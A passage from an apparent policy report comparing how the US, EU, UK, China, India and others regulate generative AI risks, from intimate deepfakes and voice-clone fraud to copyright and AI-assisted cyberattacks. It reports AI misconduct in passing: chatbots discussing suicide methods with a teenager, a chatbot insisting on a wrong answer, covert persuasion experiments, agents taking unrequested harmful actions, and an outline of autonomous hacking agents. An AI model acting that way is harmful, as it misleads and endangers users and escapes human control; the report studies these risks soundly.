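The American and British removal duties are the most similar. Since 19 May 2026, US platforms have had to remove an intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces the duty. Its chairman had written to fifteen companies, including Alphabet and X, to remind them of the date. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the penalty per violation and says the law covers websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content.

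The British duty has been in force since 29 June 2026 and is somewhat broader. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2026) explains that it covers content the platform identifies as "substantially the same", which could include a cropped copy, and that search services must stop showing the image too. *New law requires tech firms to take down non-consensual images* (UKTN, 2026) reports that companies risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, or a block on their service in Britain. Ministers must also designate a registry of known images, so that a victim can report an image once and every platform can then recognise it.

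India now gives platforms much less time, only two hours, to remove non-consensual intimate images (Aryan, 2026, *Govt toughens rules on AI content, mandates 3-hour takedown timeline*). The earlier limit for such complaints was 24 hours, according to LawStreet. Speed helps victims, since people can copy a picture thousands of times in a day. But a platform that has two hours to judge whether somebody consented, and risks its legal protection if it judges wrongly, will probably delete the image before checking. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, made a similar objection to the 48-hour rule in the United States, where it feared that people would use removal requests against lawful speech. British law partly addresses this problem by requiring the person reporting to declare that the report is true and made in good faith, and by letting the platform refuse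 if it considers that the image is not intimate.

Removal begins only after images are published, but the EU and the United Kingdom have also acted against the tools that make them. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has forbidden providers to market a system whose purpose is to make such images. It also forbids them to market a system without reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. This can apply to a general chatbot. Safeguards include cleaned training data, trained refusals, filters on requests and outputs, and ways for people to report abuse. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make such images deliberately, so someone who gets one by accident is not liable.

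Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a generator of intimate images, if a reasonable person would think that is the tool's purpose. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explain in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the offence covers apps, websites, models and bots, even when the images are consensual. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. Company officers who agreed to the offence or connived at it are also liable. A separate offence, with up to five years in prison, covers people who adapt, possess or supply generators of child abuse images. The government says that this second offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and "will not criminalise AI developers".

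The differences become clear if a company offers a general image editor that reliably undresses a colleague in a user's photograph:

- In the EU, the company breaks the law by marketing the editor without adequate safeguards, even if nobody publishes the picture.
- In the United Kingdom, the user commits an offence by creating it. The company does so only if a reasonable person would consider the editor a tool for making intimate images.
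- In India, the company must use technical measures to prevent the picture.
- In the United States, the Take It Down Act applies only once somebody publishes it. The user is then liable, and the platform must act on the victim's request.

The American approach is the usual one. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. A ban on conduct leaves more room for legitimate tools, but the authorities can normally act only after someone has been harmed. This is a serious disadvantage for sexual images, because the victim can rarely recover every copy.

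### Where the definitions differ

These laws are all binding and address the same risk, but they cover somewhat different images. For images of adults, the American, British and EU laws depend on consent. China forbids pornography in general. India's list of prohibited synthetic content includes obscene and sexually explicit material as well as non-consensual images, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). European lawmakers deliberately left out of their ban explicit AI pictures that adults make of themselves, which harm no one else, but in China these would still be obscene content.

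The EU's ban covers only realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and its explanatory text excludes partially nude pictures that show neither. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini, which many Grok users asked for, would therefore usually fall outside this ban, although other rules might apply. British law can cover some of these pictures because it treats a body part covered only by underwear as exposed.

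The remaining dispute over sexual images of children concerns those in which no real child appears. The EU's ban covers wholly synthetic abuse material, and the United Kingdom prohibits making, possessing or distributing it. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the constitution protects some virtual images made without real children, and Congress then wrote a narrower law based on obscenity. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-made images at home, but let the charges for making and distributing them stand. The disagreement is limited to a narrow set of cases, and no government defends producing or selling this material. Negotiators of a treaty on it would have to settle far fewer questions than they would for any other kind of synthetic content.

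EU lawmakers have also provisionally agreed to add AI-generated material to the list of child sexual abuse crimes, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes*.

### Chatbots and minors

Chatbots can also harm children without producing an illegal image. In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son before his death. The lawsuit does not prove what caused his death. However, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN scientific panel has since linked flattering chatbots to severe mental health harm.

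Lawmakers in California and China, though far apart politically, have chosen similar measures for chatbots. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must have safeguards against sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. China's draft rules on human-like chatbots, from December 2025, proposed a reminder after two hours of use, human intervention to take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide, and a guardian's consent before a minor used a service for emotional companionship.

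The two governments arrived at similar rules without having promised each other anything. Their rules overlap less than the reminders suggest. In California, families can enforce the law themselves, while Chinese regulators supervise providers directly and control what chatbots may say about politics. The United Kingdom has not yet settled its approach. Its 2026 act lets ministers place unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act, but the duties depend on regulations made under that power. Another new law prepares the way for a possible ban on children's access to social media, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026).

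At their summit in Évian in June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued a declaration on a safer digital space for minors. They committed to building safety into products from the start and to AI systems suited to the user's age, such as chatbots that adapt their language for children. They promised coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Tanner and colleagues report that the G7 also agreed to move from isolated national rules towards a harmonised framework among advanced economies.

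This agreement is non-binding, and governments can interpret "suited to the user's age" very differently. One might require simpler words for twelve-year-olds while another bars them from chatbots, and both could claim to have kept the promise. China is not a member. In July, at a meeting open to all 193 UN member states, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. The pledge could reach more countries, but it commits no government until they adopt it.

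### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

To imitate a voice, a fraudster needs a recording of it, which they can often find on social media. Some systems need only a few seconds of speech. The software can then read typed text aloud in that voice or convert the fraudster's own speech into it during a call. Other tools place one person's face on another's in a video. Criminals use these methods to pose as relatives in distress, bank staff, company executives or celebrities who recommend an investment.

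The best-known loss occurred at the engineering company Arup. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong joined a video conference in which all the other participants were fakes who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$25 million.

Total losses are much harder to establish. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from all reported internet crime in 2024, but this figure does not count crimes involving AI separately. Victims often cannot tell whether a voice was cloned or imitated by a person, and many never report the crime. The consulting firm Deloitte projected that generative AI could push fraud losses in the United States to $40 billion by 2027.

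States hardly disagree about what fraud is. Deceiving someone to take their money was a crime almost everywhere long before generative AI, usually regardless of the method. New rules mostly address the means of deception. In 2024, the US telecommunications regulator ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under an existing law, so automated calls that use them generally need the recipient's prior consent. China's rules on deep synthesis, its term for technology that generates or alters media, require services that edit faces or voices to tell users to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. Under India's 2026 rules, services with AI tools must prevent false documents and deceptive portrayals of people or events.

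The larger disagreement is about who pays for losses from fraud. Since October 2024, British payment firms have normally had to reimburse people tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000. The sender's and the recipient's firms split the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious transfers. US federal law protects customers against transfers they did not authorise, but usually not against those they were tricked into making. Singapore's framework for sharing losses between banks and telecommunications companies also excludes payments that the victim authorised.

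EU negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025. A bank will have to refund a customer deceived by a fraudster posing as that bank. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it will have to compensate the bank. An Australian framework lets the government require banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million.

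These differences matter more to victims than any shared statement about deepfakes. Suppose a woman hears her daughter's cloned voice on the phone and sends a stranger 5,000 pounds, euros or dollars. In Britain, she would normally get most or all of it back. In the United States or Singapore, she would probably bear the loss. Under the EU's new rule, her bank would have to refund her if the caller had cloned the voice of one of its employees, but not if the voice was her daughter's.

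Governments therefore agree more on naming fraud as a risk and on what the term means than they do for sexual images, but they agree much less on measures against it. The duties are often binding, but countries differ on which companies they apply to and which losses they cover. Governments could still cooperate on tracing money or arresting suspects without agreeing on refunds, since each already treats the underlying act as a crime.

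### False information and elections

China's rules on deep synthesis forbid anyone to use the technology to make or spread false news. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI services, content must also uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to subvert state power or damage the country's image. An article that calls for a change of government could therefore be unlawful even if it is accurate.

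The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess whether their services endanger elections and public debate, and to reduce those risks. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for failing to do so. The EU does not ban false information as such, and a user who posts a false but lawful claim commits no offence under the act. Critics regard the pressure on platforms as an indirect way of restricting such speech.

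The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most political speech, including much that is false. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked a Californian law against deceptive election deepfakes because it restricted too much speech, including parody. Officials have had more success with narrower rules. Before New Hampshire's primary election in January 2024, a political consultant arranged calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting. The telecommunications regulator fined the consultant $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, but a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

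American and European officials are also in open conflict over this. In December 2025, the US State Department barred five people from entering the country, accusing them of trying to make American platforms censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, which the EU considers part of protecting elections. The other four were campaigners, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

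Brazil's electoral court has the strictest rule among these democracies. Its 2024 resolution forbids campaigns to use synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's image or voice in order to harm or favour a candidate, even if that person agreed. A candidate who breaks the rule can lose their registration or, after the election, their office. Platforms are liable along with the author if they don't immediately remove certain content during the campaign. The ban is clear and easy to apply, but it rules out harmless uses, such as using a candidate's cloned voice to greet voters in a language the candidate doesn't speak.

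India gives the executive a larger role. Platforms must remove content within three hours of a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. The earlier limit was 36 hours. The new limit is short enough to stop a fabricated video on the eve of an election, but it leaves a platform almost no time to question an official who wants to suppress genuine, embarrassing footage.

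A realistic fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, published three days before the vote, would cause concern in all of these places. Brazil's court could order its removal and punish a rival campaign that had made it. In the EU, the platform would have to manage the risk, and national law on defamation or elections might forbid the video itself. An American candidate could sue for defamation, but would probably not win before election day. Chinese authorities would treat the video as false news, but they would also treat a genuine recording of corruption as a threat if it damaged the party's authority. All of these places object to fabricated events that mislead people about a real person, but their measures against them are only partly comparable.

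States therefore fail the meaning test because they disagree about political power, which better drafting would not change. Someone has to decide which statements are false or harmful. If a government decides this about its own critics, it could use a binding international duty to combat false information to justify censoring them. A narrow promise not to fabricate the voices or faces of candidates in other countries' elections would avoid most of this problem, but it would not cover most false information.

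### How much AI changes people's opinions

The case for restrictions depends partly on how persuasive AI is. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is especially useful because giving money costs people something, unlike changing a questionnaire answer.

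Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a more covert form of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that this was its aim. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade moved it by 21 points.

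These results are compatible. AI can argue very well when someone engages with the argument, but slipping political opinions into everyday help seems to have little effect. The large effect may also be hard to reproduce in an election, because a campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and its opponents could use one too. A small effect could still decide a close vote if a widely used assistant influenced millions of people, but the experiment concerned only one economic policy, so it doesn't show what would happen with a candidate.

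The evidence suggests that laws focused on fabricated images and voices miss part of the risk, because a chatbot can persuade people with ordinary text, without impersonating anyone. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Rules against false statements would therefore address some of the risk, but they would not cover a chatbot that changed people's minds with accurate arguments, which democracies allow any campaigner to do.

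## Unreliable answers, discrimination, privacy and copyright

Nearly every government policy on generative AI also mentions unreliable answers, discrimination, privacy and copyright. But governments often use these words for different problems, and they leave many of the details to judges. Court rulings therefore matter more for these risks than for sexual images or fraud.

### Unreliable answers

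Language models write by predicting text, so they can produce a fluent answer even when their training data lacked the facts. Developers and regulators commonly call an invented answer a hallucination. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates errors that conflict with verifiable knowledge from errors that conflict with the text or instructions a user supplied. A chatbot makes the first kind of error when it cites a court case that never took place, and the second when its summary of a contract includes a clause that the contract does not contain.

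Models also fail at tasks that need no special knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each task is easy for people, but at least one earlier model had failed it. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single try. When a group counted as solved only if a model answered each of its four tasks correctly four times, the same five solved an average of 86% of the groups.

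Small error rates add up quickly. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of getting all sixteen right would be 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 61%. The real result is better because a model's errors are concentrated in certain tasks. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on every attempt, and half from tasks that it sometimes got right. The occasional failures are harder for a company to manage, because a successful trial doesn't guarantee that the next attempt will succeed.

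However, 73% of the wrong answers in this test were errors of visual perception, so it is poor evidence about invented facts. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports the result of a factual test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The 4.2% is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, which include those where it admitted that it didn't know. A model that answered 500 of 1,000 questions correctly would therefore reach 4.2% with about 21 wrong answers.

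Less capable models do much worse. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six of them, including versions of Llama and Gemma, about concepts that do not exist. They invented a meaning 33.4% of the time but erred only 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether the concept existed, so the wording of a question can change the error rate considerably.

Whether an answer is correct can also depend on where the user lives. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found many reliable answers, but also some that gave outdated information or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

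China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to take effective steps to make content more accurate and reliable. They require effort rather than guaranteed accuracy, as a case in Hangzhou illustrates. In June 2025 a chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted the address was right, and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong. The user sued. According to Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, the court dismissed the claim because a provider is liable only if it was at fault, and a chatbot cannot make promises on its provider's behalf.

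Chinese courts are stricter when a false answer damages someone's reputation. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports one such ruling. 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), guidance that China's Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September, generally bases liability for harm caused by AI on fault. A provider becomes liable if it does not act promptly after someone notifies it that its system is producing content that violates their reputation or privacy. As Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the guidance creates no new law, but it carries considerable authority with lower courts.

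EU law does not impose a general requirement that chatbots be accurate. The AI Act requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, and lawmakers have postponed that rule. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, which covers a false claim about a living person but not the wrong date for a battle.

A regional court in Munich nevertheless held Google directly liable on 28 May 2026 for an AI Overview, a summary above its search results, that falsely linked a publisher to subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German courts hold ordinary search engines liable only after someone has reported an obvious violation, because the internet would be unusable without them. The court did not extend this leniency to the AI Overview, because it composes new statements and users can manage without it. The court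 also rejected the defence that users should check the answer themselves. Google is set to appeal, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

American federal law imposes no general duty of accuracy either. People harmed by false statements rely mainly on state defamation law, and some cases end without a ruling. Haynes Boone (2026) describes a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, whom a chatbot had wrongly placed at the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, that the parties settled after four months. In another case, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could make mistakes.

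Suppose a chatbot falsely states that a bakery was fined for selling spoiled food. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the company behind the chatbot would be liable from the start. In China, the company would normally become liable if it ignored the bakery's complaint. In the United States, the bakery would have to prove at least negligence, and a warning to users could defeat its claim.

Reliability therefore passes the naming test and much of the meaning test, since governments broadly agree that a system should do what it is supposed to do. It fails the measure test because governments assign responsibility for errors differently. All three places have binding law that applies to false statements about people, but ordinary wrong answers often have no legal consequence.

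### Discrimination

A generative system can discriminate by describing or depicting a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. It can also serve some people worse than others, for example because it works badly in their language. If an employer uses it to rank applicants, its bias can affect who gets the job.

*Navigating the Risks of Generative AI* (Huang and Liu, 2025) gives the example of image generators, which often depict engineers as white men and nurses as white women. It also describes three sources of bias identified by NIST: social norms and institutions that shape the data, data in which certain groups are underrepresented, and the judgements of people who label data and develop models.

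The groups that laws protect differ between countries:

| Legal text | Grounds of discrimination it lists |
|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Ethnicity, belief, country, region, sex, age, occupation, health |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion or belief, political or other opinion, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability, age, sexual orientation |
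| US federal employment laws | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age from 40, disability, genetic information |
| India's constitution, Article 15 | Religion, race, caste, sex, place of birth |

All four texts cover sex, religion or belief, and race or ethnicity. Only India's list includes caste by name. China's list is the only one that includes occupation, but it does not mention sexual orientation or political opinion. China's measures apply to AI providers, while the EU Charter and India's constitution mainly bind public authorities.

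These differences affect how developers test models. They often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with expected answers. In BBQ, an American benchmark, the model is given a description of two people and a question that the description does not settle. For example, the description might mention an old and a young job applicant, and the question might be which of them is bad with computers. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the text, so a model that keeps choosing the older applicant is biased.

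Such a benchmark can detect bias only against the groups it includes. Korean researchers who adapted BBQ removed questions about stereotypes uncommon in Korea and added categories such as region of origin and educational background. A model could therefore pass the American test and still consistently choose applicants from a particular Korean province as the dishonest ones. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the Chinese developer Baichuan similarly acknowledges that its models may not fully account for biases that matter outside China.

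"Discrimination" can also involve no protected group. The Chinese court's guidance covers "big-data price discrimination", according to Global Times' *China’s top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026). In this practice, a seller's algorithm charges some customers more than others for the same product, often because they are loyal and unlikely to compare prices. This may be unfair to them, but a benchmark for racial or sexual stereotypes would not detect it.

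The US federal government has changed what it means by bias. The Biden order mainly addressed unfair treatment of people in areas such as employment and housing. President Trump's July 2025 order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it treats "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts answers. The order covers only federal purchases, so companies can still sell other models to private customers.

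In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group much more than others. AI tools would often discriminate in this way, since few employers would instruct them to reject women. In another order in December 2025, he criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it could force models to produce false results. However, federal anti-discrimination statutes still apply, and workers can sue under them.

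An American official and a European one could therefore promise "unbiased AI" and want opposite changes to the same model. If 95 of 100 chief executives in an image generator's pictures are men, the European might want more women, while the American might consider any such adjustment biased, particularly if most real chief executives are men. Discrimination passes the naming test but only part of the meaning test. Measures range from purchasing rules to duties on providers. Binding law in the EU and the United States mostly applies when someone uses a system to make a decision about a person, so a stereotyped picture alone would rarely break it.

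### Privacy

Generative AI creates at least three privacy problems, which need different solutions. Developers train models on personal data, much of it from public websites. A model can reproduce some of this data in its answers or help someone infer private facts from public ones. Users create another risk when they enter confidential information into a chatbot.

Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal basis to train on personal data, even if the data are public. In December 2024, the board of EU privacy regulators took the view that a developer can rely on its legitimate interest as that basis if the training is necessary for that interest and the interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. The board also said that a trained model is not automatically anonymous.

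China's guidance reaches a similar result in fewer steps. Developers can generally train on personal information that is lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has expressly refused. They need consent if the use would significantly affect the person's rights. Judges should consider how sensitive the information is and what uses the person could have expected when publishing it.

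The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's privacy act, the best-known state law, excludes much information that people have made public. If a teacher writes about their own illness on a public blog, a European developer would still need a legal basis for using the post, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the teacher's rights. The GDPR's special protection for health data would generally not prevent this use, because the teacher chose to make the information public. A Chinese court would treat the sensitivity of the information as one factor among several. California's act would probably not apply to the post.

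Leaks in a model's answers are harder to remedy. A person can demand that a company erase their data, but developers can't simply find one person's data in a model's parameters and delete it. A filter that blocks the answer is easier to build, although the information may remain in the model. China's notice rule requires the provider to stop producing the offending content, which a filter can do. Under the court's guidance, it is also a violation of privacy to use AI to trace someone's phone number and accounts to uncover private information.

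Huang and Liu describe two incidents from 2023 involving data that users had entered. OpenAI reported a breach that may have exposed names, email addresses and payment details of about 1.2% of subscribers to its paid service. At Samsung, developers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Privacy law covers the first incident, but Samsung could not have relied on it to protect the code, because source code is normally a trade secret rather than personal data. China's 2023 measures forbid providers to unlawfully keep inputs that could identify the user. The EU's GDPR limits how long companies may keep personal data and what they may do with it. The FTC can act against American companies that break their privacy promises.

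Data protection authorities have gone further than governments in stating a common position. In August 2023, twelve of them, including those of Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United Kingdom, jointly declared that publicly accessible personal data generally remain subject to privacy law. In October 2024, sixteen authorities issued a second statement that also covered the use of such data to develop AI models. These statements are evidence of a consensus among regulators who already enforce similar laws. They don't bind the signatories' governments, and neither the FTC nor mainland China's regulator signed them.

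Siddiqui and colleagues graded the overlap between American and Chinese documents on privacy as weak, and found that the American ones put more emphasis on technologies that protect personal details while data are in use. For generative AI more broadly, privacy easily passes the naming test, and privacy authorities outside the United States and China agree fairly well on what it means. The EU's and China's measures for public training data have become more alike, although people in the EU have stronger individual rights. Privacy fails the force test mainly because so much depends on whether a country has a general privacy law.

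### Copyright

Developers copy books, pictures, music and articles to train their models, usually without asking the owners. The owners can bring a copyright claim over this copying even if the model never reproduces their works, and a separate claim if an answer closely resembles a protected work.

Suppose a company buys a novel as an e-book and copies it to train a commercial model. The publisher has added a machine-readable notice that reserves its rights.

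| Place | Main rule | Is training without a licence lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Companies may mine text and data unless the owner opts out | Probably not, because of the notice |
| Japan | An exception for uses that do not involve enjoying the work | Usually, unless it unreasonably harms the owner |
| United Kingdom | An exception for non-commercial research | Probably not, if the copying takes place there |
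| United States | Fair use, which courts decide case by case | Unsettled |
| China | No specific rule | Unsettled |

Text and data mining means using computers to find patterns in large amounts of material. The EU adopted its copyright exception for this in 2019, before the public used chatbots, so people still dispute how well it fits generative AI. Japan's 2018 rule is based on the idea that a computer does not enjoy a novel as a reader does.

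American courts weigh four factors in deciding whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers on training, but with limits. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted training on books as fair use but not the company's permanent library of pirated copies. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and that a court approved the settlement in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the writers who sued lost largely because they presented too little evidence of harm to their market. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) emphasises that both decisions depended on the facts before the judges.

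In the first appeal ruling, however, the court sided with the copyright owner. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to develop a legal search tool (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). Mills describes the ruling as a general rule that training is not fair use where a market for licences exists or is emerging. That is probably too broad, because the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Madigan (2026), who writes for an organisation of copyright owners, still considers the court's reasoning bad news for AI developers in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The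 wider question was still open in November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

European courts have disagreed about whether a generative model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because users could retrieve them with simple requests. The same month, the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. The cases involved different models and different laws, so both rulings could be correct, but they make it hard to give developers a single rule for selling a finished model across borders.

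China's Supreme People's Court considered the training question but left it open because, Zhao reports, views differed too much during drafting. The court also left open whether AI-generated content can be copyrighted. A Beijing court had recognized copyright in an AI-generated image in 2023, while the US Copyright Office refuses protection for material that AI produced without enough human creativity.

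Governments have made more progress on disclosure. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. In China, a developer that denies infringement may have to give the court evidence of where its training data came from, but an author may have to sue to get that information. Neither rule determines whether authors should be paid. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, provided they paid royalties under a compulsory licence.

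The Berne Convention, a binding copyright agreement that more than 180 countries have joined, allows exceptions to copyright only in special cases that do not unreasonably harm authors. It does not specify whether training a model is such a case, so Japan and the United Kingdom, both members, can have very different rules.

Copyright passes the naming test, and the parties broadly agree that the dispute is about copying without permission or payment. They disagree on the measure because every rule moves money between authors and AI companies. The force test doesn't settle the matter, since binding laws can require opposite things, so copyright is a shared dispute rather than a consensus. It also gives states a reason to compete, because copyright law generally applies where the copying takes place, and a developer can train in a country with permissive rules and sell the model elsewhere.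 Getty dropped its claim about training in the London case because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The AI Act has a recital meant to close this gap, under which providers should respect EU opt-outs wherever they train, but no other country has promised to help enforce them.

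## Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control

Governments also name three risks that could do damage on a much larger scale: cyberattacks that use AI, help with building weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that people can no longer control. Authorities in several countries have already recorded cyberattacks that use AI. The public evidence on weapons comes from tests that leave out important steps in building them. AI agents have already taken harmful actions that nobody asked for, but the loss of control that worries governments most is still a forecast.

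### The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026

On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the number of software flaws that AI was helping to uncover, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

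The attackers used software that connects a language model to hacking tools, creating an agent that searches for computers it can reach from the internet and tries to break in through known weaknesses. If a request fails, the agent changes it and tries again, and it uses any passwords it finds to get further into the network. Developers originally designed such software for security teams that test defences by attacking them. Criminals combined it with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models that resellers sold illegally.

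The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks, and the tools gave a typical attacker only capabilities they could have had before. But agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. For now, they are easy to detect because they produce a lot of conspicuous network traffic. The agency says good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

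American authorities describe similar attacks. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice from 5 December, reports that the campaigns had begun by October and targeted organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Both the FBI and the NCSC single out an attack tool called Artex. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. These reports are good evidence that the attacks happen, but not of how quickly they have increased.

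The FBI notice uses the term "Super Intelligence" because a Trump administration executive order requires it instead of "artificial intelligence". Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a future system far more capable than people. In a word search, American and foreign officials would therefore appear to name the same risk, although the FBI is writing about hacking tools already in use.

Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate rose from about 10 cases to more than 50. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total could be higher, but they include all unauthorised access, whether or not AI was used. *Double Trouble* (2026), by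 the staff of Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, and Sim and Teo (2026), in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, report a similar wave in South Korea. The timing fits the British and American accounts, but it can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

Governments responded mainly by helping potential victims defend themselves. The FBI published signs that organisations can use to recognise Artex, such as accounts that appear within seconds, and the NCSC urged organisations to fix long-standing weaknesses. In Japan, the ruling party spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*), and the government promised emergency measures at the end of October. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United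 States) had already warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months.

These governments agree on what a cyberattack is and give much the same advice. Breaking into someone else's computer was already a crime in all of these countries. The advice puts most of the work on organisations that could become victims rather than on the companies that build the models. Duties on those companies would help only to some extent, because they can't withdraw an open model that criminals have already downloaded.

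Tests suggest that attackers will get better tools. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. The model also completed a second simulation, which no model had previously solved, in three of ten. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by 1 December two models had solved AISI's hardest simulation, in which the designers had not planted a flaw for them to find.

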